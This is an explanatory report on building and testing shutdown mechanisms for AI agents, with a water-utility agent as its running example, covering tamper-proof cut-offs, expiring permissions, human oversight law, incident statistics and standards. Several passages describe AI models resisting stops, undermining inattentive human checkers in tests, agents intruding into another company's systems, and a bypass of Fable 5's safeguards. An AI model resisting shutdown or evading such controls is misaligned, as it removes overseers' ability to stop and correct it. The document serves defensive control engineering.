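A digital signature can handle the first of these. The operator's console signs the command with a private key, and the cut-off device checks it with the matching public key. The signature should cover the command, the agent it applies to and the time, so that nobody can alter the command, redirect it to another agent or reuse it later. Because a valid signature shows only who sent the command, the device also needs a list of who may give which commands. For example, a shift operator might be allowed to switch to the conventional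 controller but not to stop the pumps.

Authentication can also block a genuine stop if a key has expired or the system that checks identities fails in the same power cut that caused the emergency. How strict the check should be therefore depends on how much harm a false command would do. A false handover would do the water company little harm, so a light check is enough. Stopping the pumps or letting the agent back in needs a stricter one. A button inside a locked control room needs no signature, since the lock already limits who can press it.

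Perez goes further for physical equipment, proposing a marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. That suits a kitchen robot, but in a pumping station it would be reasonable only if the control triggered the gentle handover rather than an abrupt stop.

### Keeping the cut-off out of the agent's reach

The cut-off has to work even if the agent has crashed, an intruder controls it, or the model's output opposes the stop. It therefore cannot run inside the agent's program or on the agent's server, or rely on an account whose settings the agent can change. NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the computer they run on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary.

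The water company can manage with a much older device, a relay at the pumps' control panel that selects whether settings come from the agent or from the conventional controller. A small current holds the relay in the agent's position, and a spring returns it to the controller's position when the current stops, including when the relay loses power. The agent is connected only to one input of the relay, so no message it sends can move the relay.

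A separate measurement should then confirm that the stop worked. The panel could show the relay's position, and the flow meters could show whether the pumps are following the controller. If no confirmation arrives within a few seconds, a second path should act without waiting for anyone to investigate.

### Permission that runs out

A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. A designer can remove that dependence by giving the agent short-lived permissions that expire unless renewed. Some remotely driven machines already work this way, halting when no validation signal arrives. For software agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for continuous permission checks and automatic revocation. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes checking permission again at the moment an action takes effect, so that the system can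 reject an action already under way if its permission is outdated. He has implementation evidence from only one domain.

The permission has to expire before the hazard causes harm. In the earlier valve example, detection, decision and handover use 26 of the 40 seconds before the pipe bursts. If the direct cut-off fails and the company has to wait for the permission to expire, the permission can last at most 14 seconds.

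Short-lived permissions lapse more often for harmless reasons. If the renewal service is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, the water agent stops for nearly nine hours, which adds about €24 to the electricity bill. That is worth it for a company with a fallback. A company with hundreds of agents and no fallback would lose them all at once, as apparently happened to the driverless taxis in Wuhan when they lost contact with their servers. As with a heartbeat, renewal should depend on evidence that the agent is working properly, such as pressure within the permitted band.

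Some researchers propose building the same principle into the processors that run AI models, so that these stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. Perez thinks this would partly solve the problem that companies often decide for themselves whether they must stop, but he adds that its value depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. A lapse might also halt every hospital and utility that relies on the same chips, and whoever controls the renewals would be an obvious target for attackers and political pressure. No law that Perez surveyed covers the processors, so for now a builder cannot count on them to shut a system down.

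### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Whoever runs a copy then controls the model and the servers it runs on, which are two of the six sites, and the developer no longer does. Taking the model off a download platform prevents new copies but leaves existing ones running. The law does little to address this. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down derivatives only if they controlled them, and Perez found no legal instrument addressed to the platforms that distribute models.

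The water company benefits from running its own copy of the model because no developer can withdraw it overnight, on a government's orders or otherwise, and the company itself controls the interfaces, the program and the model's servers. But a developer that hosts a model can correct or withdraw it for every customer at once, while each operator of a downloaded copy has to learn about a fault and act on it. Further training can also change how a model responds to a stop request, so compliance rates measured on the original may not hold for a modified copy.

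Cut-offs at the tools, the processors and the power supply still work, because they don't depend on where the model came from. If the operator of a copy refuses to stop it, others can block what it does. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion into its systems by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose agents they were.

### Two stop paths and the failures they share

A stop path does nothing for most of the year, so it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose that a path develops 0.02 undetected failures a year and that staff test it once a year and repair whatever they find. The probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the path doesn't work when called on, is on average:

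p = λ × T / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

Here λ is the rate of undetected failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a demand comes, on average, halfway between tests. This path fails on about 1% of demands.

Now add a second path of the same quality. If the two fail independently and staff test both on the same day, the chance that both are out of order is:

p = (λ × T)² / 3 = 0.0004 / 3 ≈ 0.00013

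That is one demand in 7,500, or 75 times better than a single path. (Multiplying 1% by 1% would suggest 100 times, but both paths are more likely to be broken late in the year, so their failures overlap more than the averages imply.)

In practice, paired devices seldom fail independently. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, either of two circuit breakers could shut down the first reactor. On February 22 and again on February 25, 1983, both failed to open on an automatic signal. *Issue 75*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributes the failures to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance of one type of relay, which both breakers used. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, the second time about 30 seconds later. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that the manual command worked through a different kind of relay in the same breakers.

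After the first failure at Salem, staff restarted the reactor without realising that the automatic shutdown had failed, although the plant's computer data showed it. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then. NRC staff later argued for a method of interrupting power that used different equipment, because a single cause could disable similar equipment. The owners proposed testing the relays every 31 days.

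Engineers commonly allow for shared causes by assuming that a fixed fraction of failures, β, disables both paths together:

p = β × λ × T / 2 + ((1 − β) × λ × T)² / 3

With β at 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second about 0.00011, so the pair fails on roughly one demand in 900. The second path makes the stop only nine times more reliable, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of the Norwegian oil and gas industry, notes that outside the nuclear industry there have been few attempts to investigate such failures systematically in the field. A designer should therefore treat 10% as a guess and look for things the two paths share, such as a power supply, a software library or a technician.

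More frequent tests also help with shared failures. Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces both terms, and the pair then fails on about one demand in 12,000.

The stop path is still only half of the mechanism, because the detector has to notice the danger first. If the detector misses a share m of dangerous events, the share that gets through is:

1 − (1 − m) × (1 − p)

The table uses a detector that misses 1%, annual tests and the earlier illustrative figure of about three dangerous commands a year.

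| Stop path | Fails on demand | Dangerous events that get through | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 1% | 1.99% | Once in 16 years |
| Two paths, 10% of failures shared | 0.11% | 1.11% | Once in 29 years |
| Two fully independent paths | 0.013% | 1.01% | Once in 31 years |
| A path that never fails | 0% | 1% | Once in 32 years |

The second path is well worth having, even with shared failures. Once it is in place, further work on the stop path gains almost nothing, because detector failures account for nine-tenths of the dangerous commands that still get through. The company would do better to improve detection or to block more dangerous commands before they reach the equipment.

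All of these formulas assume that a stop path fails independently of the reason for stopping. That assumption is wrong if an intruder disables the cut-off before taking over the agent, or if the agent can change its own controls. The formulas are therefore valid only for paths that neither an intruder nor the agent can reach. Similarly, a stop request to the agent doesn't count as a second path, because the model that has to carry it out may be the part that has failed.

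## Deciding what people must still control

An automated shutdown with reliable stop paths can interrupt an agent faster than any operator could, so a provider might ask whether it must still give people a way to stop the agent themselves. The answer affects who monitors the system, who may override the shutdown and who may restart the agent.

### Whether an automated shutdown counts as human oversight

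The argument that automated shutdown satisfies Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts from the article's purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. In the earlier valve example, the pipe bursts after 40 seconds and an operator needs 90 seconds just to decide, so an automatic handover protects the town when a button would be too slow. The article also accepts a procedure "similar" to a stop button, and a provider might argue that this includes a monitor that presses the button itself.

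The wording favours the opposite reading. Article 14(4) lists interrupting the system among the things its overseers must be able to do, and a monitor that acts alone doesn't give them that ability. Under recital 73, which Perez quotes, a system should have both built-in constraints and a person who can decide "if, when and how to intervene". Fail-safe plans fall under the separate robustness requirement in Article 15.

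On the better reading, therefore, an automated shutdown can help a provider meet the robustness requirement but cannot replace a stop that a person can use. No court has settled the point, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. Proportionality still affects the form of the human stop. For the water agent, a switch in the control room is probably enough, without staff at every pumping station. Relying on automation alone would save the provider only the cost of that switch and would expose it to legal risk.

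### The case for relying on automation

People may fail to use a shutdown switch well. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to supervise algorithms. According to Perez, Green concluded that these policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by promising oversight that people cannot provide.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag events, the students using it missed more of them than those working without one. Some also followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People can also make the opposite mistake and override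 a machine that is right.

Attention also fades when a process rarely needs intervention. By the earlier figures, the water agent sends about a million safe commands for every dangerous one. Perez cites a commentary on Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who says the Act treats the overseer as a "fail safe". The law thus relies on people to watch for a rare failure, which they do badly.

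Even people who notice a problem may not stop. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that pilots do so only about 3% of the time. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar drainage problem. The pressure actually came from methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. In tests where AI models tried to undermine the people checking them, the models succeeded as much because those people grew trusting and inattentive as because the models were skilled.

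In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a similar danger when an AI system only recommends actions, because the people approving its recommendations may end up rubber-stamping them. They argue that supervision after the event no longer works to manage risk when systems act by themselves.

This evidence is strong against making a person the only protection, but much weaker against adding a person to an automated shutdown, since the monitor can still act when the operator is inattentive. The danger is that a company will accept a poorer monitor because an operator is there to catch what it misses.

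### What a person can still catch

People are needed mainly for failures that no trigger covers. Suppose residents phone the water company to say their tap water smells of fuel. If the network has no sensor for fuel, every reading looks normal and the monitor does nothing. An operator can understand the complaint, stop pumping from the suspect source and send someone to take a sample.

The person who notices a problem may not have the authority to act on it. California's refinery rules, which the state tightened after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit can then order it. The water company could adopt the same rule and extend it to the staff who answer the phones.

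Training and clear signs may also improve how people respond. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to news reports that Perez cites. The earlier victim had waited more than twenty minutes, but one faster rescue is weak evidence that the campaign helped.

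An operator is more likely to be useful with a specific task than with a general instruction to supervise. At the water company, where the monitor can check the commands, the operator could act on complaints, odd smells and reports from field crews, and hand control to the conventional controller whenever these don't fit the readings.

### Who stops harmful AI in practice

Perez's study of 1,213 reported incidents gives some idea of how often anyone or anything intervenes. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

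| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism built into the system | 32 |

Institutions account for 87% of the recorded stops. Most acted after harm had become public. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts. None of these institutional responses would be fast enough to prevent damage to a water main.

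Of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 cases lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is a typical example of missing legal authority. Its critics had documented its errors, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. The cases that lacked the technology include a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

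The balance depends heavily on the type of harm. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the economic cases, 90% of the societal ones and 83% of the informational ones, but in only 20% of the physical ones. As noted earlier, agentic systems follow the same pattern as the physical cases.

These results have several weaknesses. The two language models that coded the incidents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. It tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed,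 and changed five.

The choice of incidents matters more. A shutdown that prevents harm seldom makes the news, so the database probably misses many successful automatic stops, and the figure of 32 does not measure how well they work. Perez also counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share. Of the 51 technical gaps among physical harms, 18 involve chatbots, mostly cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, so that group is weaker evidence about machinery than its name suggests.

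### Whether an operator may overrule the shutdown

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a well-known argument for letting people overrule an automatic protection. Software on the aircraft pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, and the crews could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

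That protection was dangerous when it acted wrongly, but handing the pumps to a conventional controller by mistake is not. Letting an operator veto the handover would do more harm than good. On the earlier illustrative figures, the two-stage trigger produces about nine false trips and three genuine ones a year. If an operator could cancel trips before they took effect, and cancelled 80% of the false ones but also 10% of the genuine ones, avoiding the false trips would save about €250 a year. Cancelling the genuine trips would cost about €150,000 a year in expected burst mains. The veto would save money overall only if the operator cancelled fewer than one in about 6,000 genuine trips.

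The operator should therefore be able to bring the agent back after a handover but not prevent the handover. A veto makes more sense where the automatic action could itself endanger people. If a single contamination sensor can shut off the town's main source of water, the operator should be able to keep that source running after a second measurement shows the water is clean.

### What happens when nobody answers

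Many designs require a decision from a person, so the designer has to choose what happens if no answer comes. Under the London Metropolitan Railway's rules in 1898, the guard of a stalled train walked back and fixed small explosive charges to the rail. The driver of a following train who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

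Stopping is a good default for a train on an open line, but not for every system. If a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to stop there or at the next platform, where people can get out safely. More generally, if no one responds, a system should default to whichever state stays safe longest without human help. For the water network, that means running on the conventional controller, so the monitor should hand control to it if the operator doesn't answer a query about a suspicious command. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar default, but staff have to carry it out.

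A person who requests a stop also needs to know that the system has responded. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez points out that the alarm had worked as designed. If a worker at a pumping station presses the stop button, the panel should confirm at once that the conventional controller has taken over.

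### Who may restart the agent

The binding stop rules in AI law do not help here, but aviation has a more developed practice, as Perez recounts. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 before anyone had established the cause of the crashes. They lifted the order in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly. In 2013 they grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and allowed flights again once airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method.

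Neither order set a date for the aircraft to return, and neither required the accident investigation to finish first. Regulators needed little evidence to stop the aircraft and much more to let them fly again. The same asymmetry suits an AI agent with a good fallback, because waiting costs little. How much evidence a restart needs should depend on why the agent stopped:

| Why the water agent stopped | Who may restart it | What they need first |
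|---|---|---|
| Several late messages | The shift operator | An hour of steady communication |
| A false trip | The shift operator | A check of the readings and of the command that caused it |
| A dangerous command | The chief engineer, with the provider | A tested correction, and a week in which the agent proposes settings without controlling anything |
| The developer withdrew the model | The chief engineer | Confirmation that the restored model is the same version, or a fresh round of tests |
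| A suspected intrusion | The chief engineer and the head of security | New keys, a clean copy of the software and a review of the logs |

The company should also limit repeat restarts, for example by passing the decision to the chief engineer after a third trip in one day. At each restart, staff should check that the shutdown itself worked, as staff at the Salem nuclear plant failed to do in 1983.

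Someone has to remain responsible for the system while it is stopped. In the Lac-Mégantic disaster, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope for the night, relying partly on air brakes. Firefighters put out a fire in the locomotive and shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the brakes' air supply. The train ran away and 47 people died. Canada's regulator responded with rules for securing stopped trains, including a ban on leaving locomotives attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track. The water company likewise needs a named person to check the conventional controller for as long as it runs the pumps.

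### Who answers for a mistake

Blame often falls on the operator, because the operator was the last person who could have acted. Legal scholars call a person who absorbs responsibility without having real control a "liability sponge". Operators will also hesitate to stop the system if the company reprimands them for needless stops, and a late stop can be far worse than a needless one.

Responsibility for missed stops is hard to assign because several firms contribute to them. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a responsible party that both understands the risks and can control them. With agentic AI, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the user knows the task but may never hear of those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but give its suppliers a share of the responsibility, based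 on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented.

That approach gives sensible results for the water network. The agent's provider should bear much of the cost of a missed stop if it knew that the model handled burst mains badly and did not say so. If the water company had disabled an alarm, the cost should fall mainly on the company. An operator who hands over in good faith should face no penalty, even if nothing was wrong. Deliberate misuse is different, and London's railway byelaws punish anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The company can write most of this into its contracts and staff rules, but it cannot recover losses so easily when a government orders the stop.

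### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic raised all of these questions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5, which it provided only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

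The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive's ban on foreign nationals included those employed by Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government was concerned about a demonstrated way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If the bypass worked broadly, anyone with an account might have got help with cyberattacks, and waiting for proof of harm would have defeated the purpose of the order. Publishing the evidence might also have shown attackers how to use the bypass. Anthropic later trained a classifier to block it, so the concern had at least some basis.

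Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that the government had helped test the safeguards before release, and that no tester had found a method that bypassed them in all cases. If the company was right, the withdrawal gave little protection, since attackers could use another model. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. The government published no specific finding, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was.

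It is easier to show that the order stopped too much. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, the defenders who used Mythos 5 to find and fix security flaws lost access too. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary cleared this group first, while Fable 5, the public version, remained restricted. The less restricted version presumably returned first because Anthropic knew who its users were. If a developer can suspend particular users or capabilities, a government has a narrower option.

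Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after the government validated Anthropic's correction. Perez regards this staged return as the kind of restart that AI law neglects, although no statute required it. A water company whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have spent nearly three weeks on its conventional controller, at a cost of €67 a day, or about €1,300 in total. A company without a fallback would have had to find and test another model within hours.

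### Who should hold the power to stop a model

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote for the website Lawfare. He concluded from the episode that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. In a later Lawfare article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) similarly complain that it remains unclear who would trigger the kill switches lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off and when their use would be justified.

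Each party that could hold the power to stop a model has a serious weakness. The developer knows the model best but loses money by stopping it. A regulator is more independent but usually depends on the developer for evidence. A court can hear both sides, but rarely in time. The deployer sees the effects first but can stop only its own use of the model.

A broad stop can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" that treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

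Perez would allow emergency orders but limit them. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary. It would also set the conditions for resuming and name who could certify that the company had met them. Those affected could ask for prompt review. These limits would have answered many of Anthropic's objections without preventing the government from acting the same evening.

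Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) object in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. Officials might not be able to find the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The June order took effect quickly because Anthropic complied. An order would be much harder to enforce if the company refused or nobody could find the system.

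The more people a stop affects, the more evidence it should require. An operator who hands one town's pumps to a conventional controller on a hunch wastes at most €67 a day, so the operator should not need permission. An official who withdraws a model from hundreds of millions of users may disable equipment the official has never heard of, and should have to justify the order for as long as it is in force.

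## Testing the mechanism and judging compliance

Before the water agent goes into service, its provider has to show that the shutdown works and meets the legal requirements. Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets the provider of an AI system for water supply assess this itself. The water company, its insurer or a market surveillance authority may still review the evidence later, and each will want to see much the same things.

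### What an assessor asks for

An assessor will probably start with the provider's definition of the safe state, because a test can't be passed or failed without one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires a fail-safe state when an error or threat could cause further failures or a complete loss of function, with uncontrollable risk. Limiting the damage then takes priority, even if that means deactivating the application or, in extreme cases, destroying it. Under the catalogue, a robot vacuum cleaner can switch off, but a moving driverless vehicle might need to slow down gradually and send warning signals.

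For the water agent, the assessor would also want:

- a list of the failures that the shutdown covers
- measured rates of false and missed trips
- the time budget, and how the provider arrived at the hazard time
- a diagram showing that the agent cannot reach the cut-off
- the means by which a person can stop the agent
- the test records
- the restart procedure, with the name of whoever is in charge meanwhile

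Each test record should identify the versions of the model, program and monitor. Without these, nobody can tell whether a good result applies to the system now running the pumps.

### Which standards count in law

Technical standards explain how to produce much of this evidence, but few carry legal weight. In the EU, a provider that follows a harmonised standard can gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the standards seller iTeh Standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards under the AI Act in ten areas, including human oversight, robustness and logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Each standard that the Journal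 cites will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act.

The standards that matter most for a shutdown were still drafts in 2026. The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany until October 7, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards institute. Comments on the robustness draft, prEN 18229-2, closed on January 6, according to ISS, Serbia's standards institute. The logging draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a quality management standard, EN 18286, as published. That standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so following it wouldn't show that control of the pumps is handed over in time.

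CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. Providers get a standard sooner, but the first version may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. A provider that designs a shutdown around that version should expect the standard to be revised.

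An international standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Official Journal cites the adopted version. Even without that status, international standards are useful, because a provider without a harmonised standard has to justify its methods, and a published method is easier to defend than one the provider developed itself.

### What the standards cover

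Judging by its title, IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, seems the most promising standard. IEEE published it in July 2024 as a baseline of methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms. StandICT.eu's summary of the standard mentions procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Such a scale is good for comparing designs but less useful for a legal judgement, because someone still has to decide what rating is sufficient. IEEE is also developing a companion standard, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, on intervening when a running system behaves anomalously.

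Perez found no definition of "safe state" in the instruments he surveyed, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines it as a state that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Uncertain states count as unsafe. Under this definition, leaving the pumps at their last setting is not a safe state, because it works for only a few hours. Read literally, the definition would also exclude the conventional controller, because it wastes €67 of electricity a day, but a sensible assessor would count only consequences that amount to harm.

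Under TS 8200, a system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and carry out the controller's instructions. ISO/IEC deliberately allow the controller to be either a person or another external agent. A system with only an automated shutdown could therefore be controllable under TS 8200 and still fail the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act. The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

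The draft European standard on human oversight addresses the legal question more directly. According to DIN, one clause covers how quickly someone must react, and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The second could matter a great deal for the water agent, because nobody can react before the pipe bursts. But the draft also lists "safe state transition" as a function for the designated person, alongside disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output. That supports the reading that a fast automatic shutdown does not remove the need for a human stop. The draft covers testing for automation bias too, which few engineers would think to include when testing a stop button. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a separate international draft of guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment until February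 2026.

The most detailed text on the engineering is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report. BSI's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists it as current, and India has adopted an identical text as Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). One design it describes uses a monitor that switches to a backup built without AI, which can be another controller or a power-off. The monitor has to switch early enough for the equipment to reach a safe state despite its inertia. If the monitor also uses AI, the provider has to justify how independent the monitor is of the system it checks.

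TR 5469 also classifies AI by its role in safety. AI that makes decisions inside a safety function is at level A1. AI with an indirect effect, such as changing how often the safety function has to act, is at level C. AI that is separated so that it cannot affect the safety function is at level D, where the principles of existing safety standards apply. When the report appeared, engineers had no known way to show that the least understood class of AI was safe enough at any level except D.

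A large language model probably belongs to that class, so the water agent's provider needs a strong case for level D. The relay at the pumps provides much of that case, because the agent cannot interfere with the handover. However, the agent's dangerous commands determine how often the handover has to work, which is the report's example of level C. If a language model alone decided when to hand over, it would be at level A1, and the provider would have no accepted way to make its case.

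The TS 22440 series would add requirements to this guidance. Part 1, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, directly covers the water company's arrangement, in which a safety function without AI protects a system with AI. Companies are to use part 1 together with existing safety standards. The comment period on part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

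| Document | Status in 2026 | What it covers on stopping | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7009 | Published July 2024 | Measuring and testing fail-safe mechanisms | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published April 2024 | Safe states, transfer of control and how to test them | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; guidance only | Backups without AI, monitors, test methods | No |
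| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | In development | Requirements for AI in safety functions and for functions that guard AI | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Draft; comments closed in January | Robustness | Only once the Official Journal cites it |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comments closed in October | Human intervention, reaction time, moving to a safe state | Only once the Official Journal cites it |

### Injecting faults

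Testing starts with deliberate faults. For each fault, the company writes down the correct response and a time limit beforehand, because testers who see the result first may talk themselves into accepting it. A short list for the water agent might be:

| Fault | How to inject it | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws the model | Block the model's replies | The controller takes over after three missed messages |
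| A dangerous command | Order a valve to slam shut in a simulation | The program blocks the order, or the controller takes over in time |
| A stuck sensor | Replay one tank reading for an hour | The monitor notices that the level no longer matches the flow |
| The monitor crashes | End its program | The relay switches to the controller |
| The relay loses power | Disconnect its supply | The spring moves it to the controller's position |
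| A forged restart command | Send one without a valid signature | The agent stays out of service and the log records the attempt |

Much of this testing has to happen in a simulation, because slamming a valve shut on a real main could burst the pipe. TR 5469 recommends using real-world tests to validate the simulation. The water company could close a real valve slowly, measure the pressure and compare it with the simulated figure. If the monitor contains a neural network, testers can also alter individual weights to imitate hardware faults.

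In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) simulated a frozen sensor to test a mechanism designed for settings such as elderly care. The mechanism keeps a score that rises when people respond to an agent with slow replies, refusals or abandoned tasks, and a person takes over when the score passes a set limit. Because the score comes from the interaction log, it can still rise when the sensor is frozen. Over 100 simulated runs, the rate of unnoticed failures was 96% with a design that relied on the sensor and almost zero with this mechanism.

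The designers built the simulation so that the log still contains useful signs of trouble after the sensor freezes, and the result depends on this. The water company's pumps would not provide signs like impatience with the agent, so the company would need a different independent signal, such as a flow meter.

### Testing each stop path alone

Staff should test each stop path with the others disabled, because a working path can hide a broken one. If they trip the monitor and press the operator's button together, the relay will move even if the button's wire has come loose. After triggering each path, they should check the flow meters to confirm that the controller has taken over. At the Salem nuclear plant, the manual command worked after the automatic one had failed, so checking only whether the reactor had shut down would have missed the fault.

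The water agent has at least four paths to test: the monitor, the operator's button, the expiry of the agent's permission, and the relay's response to a power failure. After each handover, testers should keep sending settings from the agent's side to confirm that the equipment ignores them.

Each test should also cover the whole path from the sensor to the valve's movement. In OpenAI's September 2026 incident, the alert worked but the automatic shutdown failed. If the fault lay in the connection between the alert and the stop command, separate tests of each might have passed.

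### Rehearsing a full shutdown and restart

A full rehearsal takes the agent out of service while the network is busy, for long enough that slow problems can appear. Ten minutes on the conventional controller proves little, because the tanks take hours to overflow or run dry. The company could switch to the conventional controller just before the morning peak and run it for a week, using about €470 of extra electricity. A crew should be ready to run the pumps by hand in case that controller is faulty.

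Some failures appear only under load, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. A company with many agents should rehearse stopping them all at once and monitor whatever they share, such as the service that renews their keys, the log and the staff who answer queries.

Testers should examine the restart as carefully as the stop. In TS 8200, a transfer of control has two parts, in which one controller releases the system and another takes it over. ISO/IEC warn of uncertainty on both sides during the transfer. If the two parts overlap, the pumps may receive conflicting settings, and if there is a gap, they receive none. Testers should also check that the agent reads the current tank levels before it acts, that it doesn't resume tasks from before the shutdown, and that the pressure stays within limits as control returns.

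### How little developers have published

There are few published results of such rehearsals on AI systems. Most tests cover only one part of a stop. Khan tested the cancellation functions of frameworks, Biyani and colleagues measured whether models comply with stop requests in replayed tasks, and Almohammadi and colleagues simulated an escalation mechanism. None of these tests stopped and restarted a complete system in service.

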